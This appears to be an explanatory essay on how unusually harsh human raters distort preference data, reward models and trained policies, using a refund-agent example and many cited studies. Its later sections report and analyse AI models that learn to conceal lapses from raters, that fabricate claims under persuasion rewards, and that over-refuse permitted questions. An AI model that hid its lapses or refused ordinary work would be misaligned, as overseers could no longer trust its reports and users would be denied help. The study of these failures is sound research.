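A rater who compares two answers can't punish one without favouring the other. In the closest experiment, the targets were people. Clavien, Tanner and colleagues (*Choosy Moral Punishers*, 2012) visited school classes posing as representatives of a music company. They showed 297 students recordings of two violinists and asked them to vote on which one should get a record deal. One violinist played better by professional standards. About half of the students heard that she had repeatedly sabotaged her fellow students, for example by mistuning their instruments before concerts.

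The vote was free and anonymous, and most students believed it was real. Future teachers gave the better violinist 37 percent fewer votes when they knew about the sabotage. Future police officers and high school students gave her only about 2.5 percent fewer, which could easily be due to chance. Many of them had noticed her behaviour, but most of those who mentioned it said they had decided to ignore it.

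So people don't always punish, even when they lose nothing by it. The evidence for a difference between the groups is only moderately strong (p is about 0.03), and the 66 future teachers came from just three classes. If the difference is real, developers who recruit raters from one profession could get quite different penalties from those who recruit from another. Students also favoured whichever violinist they saw last, and in the statistical model this effect was about as large as the effect of the sabotage on the future teachers.

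Raters have a better reason than these students to count a lapse, because the refund lie is part of the answer they are judging, while the sabotage had nothing to do with how the violinist played. Choosing between two replies also limits how much a rater's anger can affect the result. Suppose the friendly lie is 2 points better than the stiff but honest reply in everything except honesty. A rater who deducts 3 points for the lie and one who deducts 10 will both choose the honest reply.

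### Praise and blame as messages

A rater who gives an answer the lowest possible score may mean "never do this", not that the answer was exactly five points worse than a 6. Between 2015 and 2019, before most people had used a chatbot, several related teams studied how people use reward and punishment to teach learners, many of them virtual dogs.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues asked 39 people to train dogs to reach a house by following a path and staying out of a garden. After each step, participants chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Most of them praised steps along the path and scolded steps into the garden, but the praise outweighed the scolding. A dog that walked along the path and then cut back through the garden to its starting point would earn 1.20 points on average for the six steps. The total was positive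 for 36 of the 39 participants.

A dog that tried to collect as much praise as possible would therefore keep circling and never enter the house. Participants seem to have understood what dogs like, since 92 percent said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing. But they apparently didn't expect the dog to add up the praise, which they used to tell it whether its last step was right.

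They also didn't all mean the same thing by their feedback. Seventeen people praised correct steps and scolded incorrect ones. Another 17 praised any step that stayed on the path, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Raters could differ in the same way. If the refund agent replied only that it couldn't discuss returns, one rater might give it a good score for not lying and another a bad score for not helping.

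In a second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct steps less as the dog improved, but on the last day 24 of them still gave more reward than punishment over the loop as a whole. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports three more sets of experiments in which people showed the same strong tendency to use rewards and punishments as messages.

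People also seem to think a punishment can work just by sending a clear message. In *Punishment*, participants expected punishments that communicated clearly but imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as punishments that imposed one, and in some situations they preferred the ones that didn't. This makes it more plausible that raters see a low score as a real punishment.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people judge an action partly by how the learner has been behaving. Mechanical Turk participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and it behaved accordingly on its first two walks. A bad dog walked straight across the forbidden squares, an alright dog avoided them but took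 a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

On the third walk, every dog took the detour, and participants scored its first step on a scale from −50 to 50. The average score was 9.8 if the dog had been bad earlier, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The last two scores don't differ significantly from each other, but both are clearly lower than the first. On average, people praised the step only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour, and otherwise criticised it.

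MacGlashan and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual. The advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose the stiff but honest refund reply is worth 5 points. If the agent usually lies and its replies are worth 2 on average, the honest reply has an advantage of +3. If its usual replies are worth 6, the same reply has an advantage of −1.

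### When a learner reads a message as an amount

If the refund agent treated +3 and −1 as fixed values of the reply, it would receive contradictory evidence about the same words, even though the trainer had been consistent. Praise that fades as the learner improves causes a similar problem. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that could unlearn a behaviour because its learning method treated the trainer's feedback as a fixed value, regardless of what the robot had been doing before.

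*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) describes a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. A student who only wants the praise will probably stop writing them when the mentor stops reading, but one who takes the praise as information about good writing will continue. Machines that maximise people's rewards have often unlearned what they knew or picked up habits that their trainers didn't notice.

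Trainers who mostly punish seem to be rare. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted trainers by when they gave explicit feedback rather than staying silent, which can also convey a message. In two studies with volunteers, some of whom the researchers had recruited for their experience with dogs, trainers mainly used reward in 125 sessions, used both reward and punishment in 93, mainly used punishment in 6, and rarely gave any feedback in 3. Among Mechanical Turk workers who trained a dog, 85 percent of the 178 sessions used both, and only one relied mainly on punishment.

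Suppose a trainer rewards 90 percent of correct actions, punishes 10 percent of wrong ones, and never rewards a wrong action or punishes a correct one. Silence then follows 10 percent of correct actions and 90 percent of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence makes it 90 percent likely to be wrong. If the trainer mostly punished instead, silence would mean that the action was probably right. A learner that records silence as zero discards this information.

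Loftin and colleagues built a learner that treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which action the trainer wanted. It learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 percent for two learners that treated feedback as numbers and averaged it. Another version also inferred what each trainer's silence meant and needed fewer steps to learn the whole task.

People used reward and punishment in much the same way whether they were training a dog or a robot. Raising the bonus for good training from 25 to 75 cents also made little difference, with the share of sessions that used both reward and punishment going from 85 to 88 percent. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24 percent of sessions relied mainly on reward, compared with 14 and 10 percent without the cry, but the paper's tests found no significant difference.

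These were simple tasks with a handful of actions, and developers train language models differently. But a reward model trained on scores from 1 to 7 still treats them as amounts. If a rater uses a 1 to mean "never do this", the model learns only a five-point gap between that answer and a 6. A version of the dog's loop could also arise if training adds up scores over a conversation. Raters might deduct 2 points for a lie but give 3 for a graceful confession in the next message. An agent that lied and then confessed would gain a point, perhaps more than it would get for an ordinary honest reply. Having raters choose between two answers avoids part of the problem, because they don't specify how much better one answer is.

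### Paying to teach an AI fairness

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports what is probably the closest experiment to punitive rating. Participants played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, half with supposed human proposers and half with an AI. The proposers offered them $1 to $6 out of $10. Some participants learned that their decisions would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this every round.

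In the first experiment (213 people analyzed), people who were training an AI rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less than people who weren't (p = 0.01). They might have hoped for better offers in the later session, so the second experiment added a group whose AI would only meet other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the group without training (p < 0.001), and about as many as people who expected to meet the AI themselves.

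People were thus willing to pay a little to make an AI fairer to strangers. The experimenters paid out 5 percent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a 3-dollar offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or about 0.6 cents on average. Raters are in nearly the same position, since a harsh decision costs them nothing.

In the second experiment, people who were training an AI also rejected more offers of 4 dollars, which Treiman and colleagues had classified as fair. The first experiment found no such difference. If the later result holds up, it suggests that people apply a stricter standard when they teach than when they play, which could lead raters to penalise too heavily relative to the harm done. Participants rejected offers from humans and AI about equally often, and the proposer who lost the money wasn't necessarily the one who would learn from the rejection, so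 the result isn't evidence that people are stricter with AI than with humans.

The webcam makes the result a little harder to interpret. Only people in the training groups saw it, and a picture of a camera could make people feel watched and want to look principled. Participants also didn't know how the AI would learn from them, so some may have rejected an offer as a lesson and others because they thought the AI would copy them.

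Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found the same shift in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People who had trained an AI continued to reject more offers in a later session, even after hearing that their choices would no longer train anything. The researchers call this a habit, though participants may just have wanted to be consistent. Either way, a person who rates answers for months might keep a stricter standard from one project to the next.

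In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would later respond to their own offers. They could have earned more by accepting low offers, which would have taught the AI to accept low offers from them, but they rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. But someone could also deliberately give up money for fairness, so the choice alone doesn't show how much thought went into it.

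These experiments support the claim that people get stricter when they know they are teaching. But none of the participants scored a written answer or caught an AI in a lie, so the results can't show how many points a rater would deduct from the refund agent.

### Labels and disagreements

Research on authorship labels comes closer to the rater's task, but it mostly concerns quality. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people chose which of two passages better matched a literary style. They chose GPT-4's passage 47.8 percent of the time when it was labeled as written by an AI, and 61.5 percent of the time when it was labeled with a human author's name. The original labels contrasted a famous writer with a machine, but replications with plainer labels, such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", showed a similar bias.

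A reader's dislike of AI writing could therefore lower the agent's score even if the reader thinks its lie is no worse than a clerk's. To separate that dislike from the reader's judgment of the lie, researchers would need to test both labels on an honest reply too, and make the labels believable. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) preferred comments by humans to comments by AI, but some doubted the labels, suspecting an AI when a comment was polished and a person when it had typos.

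Replacing the raters with AI models wouldn't necessarily remove this bias. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer gave lower ratings to papers that declared an AI as their author, but none significantly penalised papers that declared AI help with writing or code. When papers declared an AI research agent, one reviewer, Argon, rated them 0.48 points lower on average, with 44 papers rated lower and 8 rated higher.

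Human raters also disagree a lot about harm. *StereoTales* (2026) asked people and language models to rate how harmful stereotypes in AI-written stories were. Ratings of the same item typically had a standard deviation of 1.00 among people, so two people picked at random would typically differ by about a point. The typical standard deviation among the models was 0.61, and they also avoided the most extreme score.

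*ManagerBench* (2025) asked people to judge the harm in decisions that an AI manager might make. It attributes most of the variation in their ratings to differences in how strict people are to begin with, but only three annotators rated the same 20 examples, too few to be confident of this. The AI's incentive for choosing the harmful option hardly affected the scores. Because people were rating harm, and a bad motive doesn't make a decision more harmful, this result doesn't show that people judge machines by outcomes.

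If strictness varies this much between people, one low score for the refund lie could come from a rater who is strict, angry or applying the guidelines fairly. A developer who collects only one score per answer cannot tell which.

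## How does an extra penalty change preference data and the reward model?

An extra penalty for moral lapses changes which answers win comparisons, and a reward model trained on those comparisons learns a larger penalty. A general dislike of AI does not affect comparisons between two AI-written answers. Both results are derived from a standard mathematical model of how people choose, not measured, and the worked examples use hypothetical numbers.

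### How a rater chooses

Suppose a rater values an answer at

u = q − λm

Here q is the answer's quality and m is the size of its moral lapse, which is zero if there is none. The penalty weight λ is the quality the rater deducts per unit of lapse.

Raters don't always pick the answer they value more, because the difference may be small or their attention may slip. The Bradley-Terry model, a common basis for reward models, turns the difference in value into a probability:

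P(A over B) = σ(u_A − u_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the rater values both answers equally, each wins half the time. An answer that is one unit better wins 73 percent of the time, and one that is three units better wins 95 percent.

Training reverses this calculation. It adjusts the reward model's scores, r, to make the following sum over all comparisons as small as possible, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*:

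log(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

This term is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule and the reward model is flexible enough, the gap between the scores of A and B approaches u_A − u_B as comparisons accumulate. That gap includes the raters' λ, whatever its value.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the Bradley-Terry model allows raters to misjudge answers but assumes their biases are independent random draws with the same spread. Such biases average out over many comparisons, but a habit of over-penalising lapses doesn't, because it pushes every comparison involving a lapse in the same direction.

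### Why a general dislike of AI cancels out

Now suppose the rater also deducts d units from anything an AI wrote, so that u = q − λm − d. If an AI wrote both answers, the rater deducts d from each, and the difference is

u_A − u_B = (q_A − q_B) − λ(m_A − m_B)

The dislike cancels out when the two answers are compared. So does the strictness of a rater who marks every answer down by the same amount. The penalty weight remains in the comparison whenever one answer contains a bigger lapse than the other.

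A uniform dislike does matter when raters compare AI answers with human-written text. In *The human-authorship halo*, readers chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels, and 61.5 percent with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels moves the deduction d from the AI text to the human text, so the gap between their scores changes by 2d. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the shift from 47.8 to 61.5 percent corresponds to a d of about 0.28. With a deduction of that size, an AI text as good as its human rival would win 43 percent of the time.

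Not every study finds such a dislike. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that authorship labels on short stories had no reliable overall effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. Even where the dislike exists, the reward model normally receives only the texts and not the rater's opinion of AI, so it can reproduce the dislike only by giving lower scores to features typical of AI writing, such as certain stock phrases. The dislike then no longer cancels out when an AI wrote both answers, because one may contain more of those phrases.

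An extra penalty also matters when a developer uses a fixed score threshold, such as keeping only answers that score at least 5 out of 7 as examples for further training. If a rater takes one point off everything an AI wrote, an answer that would have scored 5 gets a 4, and the developer discards a good answer. The penalty also fails to cancel when different people score the two answers being compared. If a rater who dislikes AI scores answer A and a more neutral colleague scores answer B, A loses a point because of who read it.

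### A better answer with one small lie

A customer asks the shop's agent how to return a jacket. Answer A gives the correct deadline, explains how to print the label and says when the refund will arrive. It also falsely claims that a manager has just double-checked all this. Answer B gives only the deadline. A's quality is 1.5 units higher than B's, and its harmless lie counts as one unit of lapse. Suppose the rating guidelines call for deducting one unit for this lie. A λ above 1 then over-penalises it relative to the guidelines.

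| Raters | A's value minus B's | A wins | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have λ = 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 1 |
| All have λ = 3 | −1.5 | 18% | 3 |
| 70% have λ = 1, 30% have λ = 3 | 0.5 or −1.5 | 49% | 1.54 |
| 70% have λ = 1, 30% have λ = 10 | 0.5 or −8.5 | 44% | 1.76 |

In the third row, A wins 0.7 × 62 + 0.3 × 18, or about 49 percent of comparisons. B wins most comparisons even though 70 percent of the raters followed the guidelines and would usually pick A. A punitive share of 28 percent is enough to produce this reversal.

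The last column shows the single λ that would produce the same win rate if all raters were alike. A win rate of 49 percent corresponds to a gap of about −0.04. Since the gap is 1.5 − λ, the fitted λ is about 1.54. A reward model that has learned the value of quality from other pairs would therefore deduct about 1.5 times as much for the lie as the guidelines require.

The fourth row shows that the number of punitive raters matters more than how angry they are. Raters with a λ of 10 raise the group's average penalty weight to 3.7, but the fitted value rises only to 1.76, because a rater, however angry, can only reject A.

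The fitted λ also depends on which answers the raters compare. The 70–30 group from the third row would produce a λ of 1.37 if A and B were equally good, and 1.81 if A were three units better. A reward model trained on all these pairs would fit a compromise between such values, so two developers could learn different penalties from the same raters if they used different pairs.

The developer also can't tell from the win rate what mix of raters produced it. A group in which everyone had a λ of 1.54 would also choose A 49 percent of the time. In a more extreme example from Halpern and colleagues, an even split could come from people who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater. To find a punitive minority, the developer therefore needs more information,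 such as several judgements from each person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when raters have hidden differences and there are more than two possible answers, a reward model that can score each answer separately ranks them by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. According to Halpern and colleagues, this favours answers that nobody strongly objects to over answers that divide people. If some raters are punitive, an excellent answer with a small lapse is likely to divide people, so it could lose to a bland answer that most raters like less.

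### Close calls change the most

An extra penalty changes many more choices when the answers are close in quality. In the example, raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers A's share by 44 percentage points. If A were six units better than B, the same increase would lower it by only four points, from 99 to 95 percent.

In the mixed group, the punitive raters change about 13 percent of all choices between A and B. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a public set of comparisons, then trained reward models on it. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved with 16 percent of the labels swapped for a small model, and with 33 percent swapped for a larger one. Swapping a tenth of the labels reduced the share of pairs that the models ranked correctly by only 0.9 percentage points.

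Swapping the labels on the closest 30 percent of pairs nearly destroyed Wu's reward signal, while swapping the clearest 30 percent left it largely intact. Punitive raters also mostly change close calls, so they may do more harm than we would expect from their number. But they always change them against the answer with the lapse, whereas Wu swapped labels regardless of content, so we can't tell from Wu's results how much the penalty itself would grow. The results do suggest that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the problem.

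### When both answers lapse, or nobody notices

If both answers contain an equally bad lie, the penalties cancel and only quality counts. An answer that is 1.5 units better then wins 82 percent of the time, whether λ is 1 or 3. The data show a lying answer as a clear winner and contain no information about how bad the lie was. A developer whose model lies in nearly every answer to a question could collect thousands of such comparisons without teaching the reward model anything about lying.

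Scores can instead lose information about quality. Suppose two lying answers would deserve a 6 and a 4.5 without their lies. A rater who deducts five points gives both the lowest possible score, 1, and the difference in quality disappears. A punitive rater choosing between two such answers might also stop caring which is better and pick one at random, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The formula also assumes that raters notice every lapse. Suppose all raters have a λ of 3 but notice A's lie only half the time. They choose A 18 percent of the time when they notice and 82 percent when they don't. The average is 50 percent, which gives a fitted λ of 1.5. Harsh but careless raters can therefore produce almost the same data as a group with a small punitive minority.

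The two cases have different consequences if some lies are easier to spot than others. The reward model could then learn a penalty of 3 for obvious lies and none for well-hidden ones, and harsher raters would widen that difference. A rater could spot the refund agent's original lie only by reading in the log that the agent had looked up the 30-day rule. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) argues that raters rarely inspect an agent's whole history, so training can reward deception they don't see.

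Raters can overlook a lot, even on a short page. Wu had 50 people choose between two AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91 percent of these swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. Noticing a swapped answer and noticing a lie both depend on how carefully people read, though they aren't the same task.

### Majority votes hide disagreement

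When several raters judge the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice. In the worked example, with a very large panel, the majority switches from A to B once more than 28 percent of raters are punitive. If 25 percent are punitive, A wins with 51 percent of the vote, and the punitive raters' choices don't affect the reward model. If 30 percent are punitive, B wins, and the reward model is trained on the same label as if every rater had rejected A.

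Small panels preserve more of the disagreement among raters. If a developer draws three raters at random for each of many similar pairs, A still wins about 49 percent of the panel votes, because some panels contain more punitive raters than others. The reward model can then learn from all the labels together that the choice is close, even though each label looks decisive.

Raters often disagree in this way. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of preference data in which at least three people had judged most pairs of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, and at least one of them felt strongly, in 39 percent of pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other. Most disagreements were about things like length and format. Safety played a part in 16 percent of the disagreements in the first collection and none in the second,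 so lapses are probably a less common reason for raters to disagree.

Reward models trained on majority labels scored the two responses in a pair about as far apart when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on every rater's label made the models' preferences less extreme but didn't solve this problem. So keeping every label preserves the evidence of disagreement in the data, but an ordinary reward model may still fail to reflect it.

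Majority labels can also depend on who takes part. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. This reversed the majority's judgment of whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13 points out of 100. Removing inconsistent raters wouldn't necessarily remove punitive ones, since a person can consistently give every lie the lowest score.

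### How the penalty spreads to harmless features

Suppose half of the shop agent's replies about returns contain a lie. Four in five of the replies with a lie also offer a discount, but only one in five of the others do. Raters know the return policy and penalise only the lies. The reward model can detect the discount offer but can't check replies against the policy.

For this reward model, a discount offer is the best available clue that a reply contains a lie. If two replies are otherwise equally good, raters more often reject the one with the discount, because it is more likely to contain a lie. With a λ of 1, the reward model learns to deduct 0.57 units for offering a discount. With harsher raters, at a λ of 3, the deduction roughly doubles to 1.22 units. Honest replies that offer a discount get the same deduction, although discounts are harmless and no rater objected to them.

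*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways such a feature gains weight. It may be more common in the answers that raters chose or rejected. Or it may be correlated with something raters do care about, and receive some of the weight that belongs to that. Collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't help, because they contain the same pattern.

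Their proofs concern direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that skip the reward model. They assume that features simply add up and that differences in score are small, but experiments with neural networks and language models showed the same mechanisms. There is at least one exception, which is that with enough data, a perfect measure of the lapse, and raters who followed the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, the model would assign the whole penalty to the lapse, however often discounts came with it. The problem is probably worse for lies that people can recognise only with the log or the shop's rules.

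The reward model relies less on the harmless feature if developers add pairs that differ only in that feature and label them as ties. For the shop, such a pair could be two equally honest replies, only one of which offers a discount. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, got similar reductions with fewer ties by choosing the most useful ones. But developers can't easily list every feature that happened to accompany a lapse, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature can shift the pressure to other features.

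Such errors can occur even when raters agree unanimously. A reward model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so improving its fit to one group of comparisons can worsen its fit to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that scores answers by adding up fixed features can rank answer B above answer A even if every rater prefers A. A strong penalty for lies in thousands of sales conversations could therefore lower the score of an honest sales reply that all raters liked.

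Some real reward models may show this spread. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One of them gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence, as a penalty for harmful content should. But several words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", also scored very low in some models. Christian and colleagues think such words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected answers used for training. If so, raters objected to what the answers said about a group, and the models learned to give the group's name a low score. This explanation is plausible, but the word scores alone can't confirm it.

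### Have reward models learned raters' biases?

Reward models pick up patterns from their training data that raters may not have intended. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that raters in a widely used set of comparisons chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. The researchers then added jargon to answers while changing as little else as possible. On these pairs, reward models trained on the same data disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time. A slight tilt in the data may therefore become a strong preference in the model, although the comparison can't prove that the tilt was the cause.

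More worryingly, reward models can penalize a dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used a set of rules to translate the texts in a standard test of reward models from White Mainstream English into African American Language. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to the original texts. They also matched human preferences less well on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them.

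The second result may have more to do with the translations than with the dialect. People rated texts translated with some of these rules as only moderately natural, and a reward model might mark down any awkward sentence. On human-written texts, six models significantly favoured White Mainstream English, while nine significantly favoured African American Language. The models had to score these texts without a prompt, which weakens the comparison. Still, the mixed result makes it hard to conclude that reward models generally penalise the dialect.

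Raters could plausibly introduce such a bias. Mire and colleagues cite research showing that people who label tweets for toxicity are more likely to mark a tweet as offensive if it is in African American Language. If raters punish offensive answers heavily and mistake a dialect for offensiveness, a higher λ would also increase the penalty on answers in that dialect.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinion survey answers that seven reward models scored highest with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people better overall than others, but they tended to match the same groups well or poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people in the South and people with less formal education. This similarity suggests that the models share some source of bias, but three of the seven came from the same developer, so they aren't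 seven independent pieces of evidence.

None of these studies tested punishment. To test it, researchers would have to vary the severity of a lapse, compare the reward model's penalty with a baseline such as the guidelines, and trace any excess to the raters. The studies on dialect and opinions make it plausible that a reward model could learn an excessive λ, but they don't show that any has.

Developers usually build reward models from language models that already have biases, so a biased reward model doesn't prove that the raters were biased either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical comparisons, starting from either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words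 about relationships, such as "love". It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to narrow the difference, and a third family of models, Qwen, remained different even then. If attitudes to lying work the same way, two developers who hire the same raters and use the same guidelines could still produce reward models that penalize the same lie differently.

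## What does a model learn from a penalty that is too high?

A model that is penalized too heavily for moral lapses may commit fewer of them, but it may also refuse harmless requests or hide its lapses better. Experiments clearly show that penalties for wrong answers can lead to needless refusals. The evidence for concealment is weaker and comes mostly from training that rewarded convincing answers, without excessive penalties.

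### From scores to behaviour

During training, developers try to raise the policy's average score while limiting how far it drifts from the model they started with, which they call the reference model. They subtract β times the drift from the average score, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Their usual measure of drift is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model. The best policy under this rule is

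π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score and ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r − β log(π*/π_ref) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π* gives the formula. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

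In the earlier example, the shop's agent could write answer A, which is full and helpful but falsely claims that a manager has double-checked it, or answer B, which gives only the deadline. Under the guidelines, A scores 0.5 more than B. When 30 percent of the raters were punitive, the reward model deducted an extra 0.54 for the lie. With β = 0.5, this multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(−0.54/0.5), or about 0.34. If all raters had a λ of 3, the extra penalty would be 2, which would multiply the odds by about 0.018.

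If the reference model writes A and B equally often, a policy trained on the guidelines' penalty would choose A over B 73 percent of the time. Adding the extra 0.54 to the penalty would lower that to 48 percent, and adding the extra 2 instead would lower it to 5 percent.

A smaller β increases the effect of a given penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 to 0.05 as typical values. If the scores were on a similar scale to that paper's, an extra penalty of 0.54 at β = 0.05 would divide A's odds by almost 50,000. With β this small, the policy nearly always gives the highest-scoring answer, so an extra penalty matters mainly when it changes which answer scores highest.

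A high penalty doesn't have to do damage. The agent could also write answer C, which is A without the sentence about the manager. Neither B nor C contains a lapse, so the penalty lowers the probability of A but leaves the odds between B and C the same, whether λ is 1, 3 or 10. If raters are outraged by a real lie, and the reward model correctly identifies which sentence is the lie, the developer gets an agent that is both helpful and honest. This requires the reference model to write C sometimes already, because the formula multiplies that model's probabilities and can't raise one from zero.

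### Three ways to avoid a penalty

A policy can avoid the penalty if it stops committing the lapse, as when the agent leaves out the manager. It can also avoid the whole subject, by refusing to discuss returns or by hedging until nothing in the reply could be wrong. Or it can make the lapse harder to notice. The model doesn't have to intend any of this, because training reinforces the answers that score well among those it already produces.

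A model that can't be sure of getting an answer right can score higher by avoiding the subject. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and a refusal earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p averages p − λ(1 − p) points per answer, so it should answer only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). An agent that answers questions about returns correctly 90 percent of the time averages 0.8 points per answer when λ is 1. When λ is 10, it loses an average of 0.1 points per answer, so it would do better to refuse every question about returns.

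Concealing lapses earns a higher average score than admitting them when raters miss enough of the concealed ones. If raters deduct 3 points for an admitted lapse and 6 for a concealed lapse they catch, but catch only 20 percent of concealed lapses, concealing loses 1.2 points on average, 1.8 fewer than admitting. With β = 0.5, that difference multiplies the odds of concealing over admitting by about 37. To reverse this, raters would have to deduct more than 15 points for each concealed lapse they catch.

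Harsher raters can make this problem better or worse. If they double both penalties, the penalty is 6 for admission and 2.4 for concealment, so the advantage of concealing doubles. But an honest answer has no penalty, so a concealed lapse can score higher only if the lapse itself gains points. If the false claim about the manager makes the reply seem 2 points better, the concealed lie scores 0.8 points higher than an honest reply under the original penalties and 0.4 points lower under the doubled ones. The harsher penalty would stop the lie in this case, but it would also discourage any agent that still lied from admitting it, unless the developer rewarded honest admission separately.

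### Does the penalty stop the lapse?

Penalties reduce misconduct, but unevenly. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. The prosecutor's main reward was the increase in an AI juror's reported probability of convicting. With a sceptical juror and no penalty, fabricated claims rose from about one to more than six per game.

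The researchers then deducted 0.3 for each kind of forbidden strategy that an AI judge found in a game. Each deduction was a third of the most a prosecutor could gain by persuading the sceptical juror. The average number of such strategies per game fell by 57 percent for one model and 55 percent for the other, but the prosecutors improved far less at persuading the juror.

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies such as threats and pressure. Fabrication and misrepresentation were harder to remove, perhaps because the penalty counted the kinds of strategy used, not each use, so a prosecutor who had made up one piece of evidence could make up another without increasing the penalty. The same judge assigned the penalties and counted the strategies afterwards, so part of the measured improvement could reflect misconduct that the judge no longer detected.

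### Refusing too much

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the effect of penalty size most directly. They trained copies of a small model on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Each copy earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", and lost between 0 and 20 points for an error.

With no penalty, the model almost never said "I don't know" and got about 15 percent of the puzzles wrong. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut errors to below 2 percent, and the model mostly declined the hard puzzles. A penalty of 10 cut errors to below 1 percent, and a penalty of 20 led the model to decline every puzzle. Around step 80 of training, the model with a penalty of 10 declined 97 percent of the easy puzzles. By step 300 this had dropped to 10 percent, so a developer who stopped training early would have released a far more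 cautious model.

On competition mathematics, a penalty of 10 reduced a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 percent but raised its refusals from almost none to 34 percent. The model gave up roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, but not for homework help.

Training can also make a model refuse more often than the scoring rule justifies. Che and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of questions it usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything would lose points overall. On 500 new questions of the kind it usually got right, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, it still got 94 to 97 percent right.

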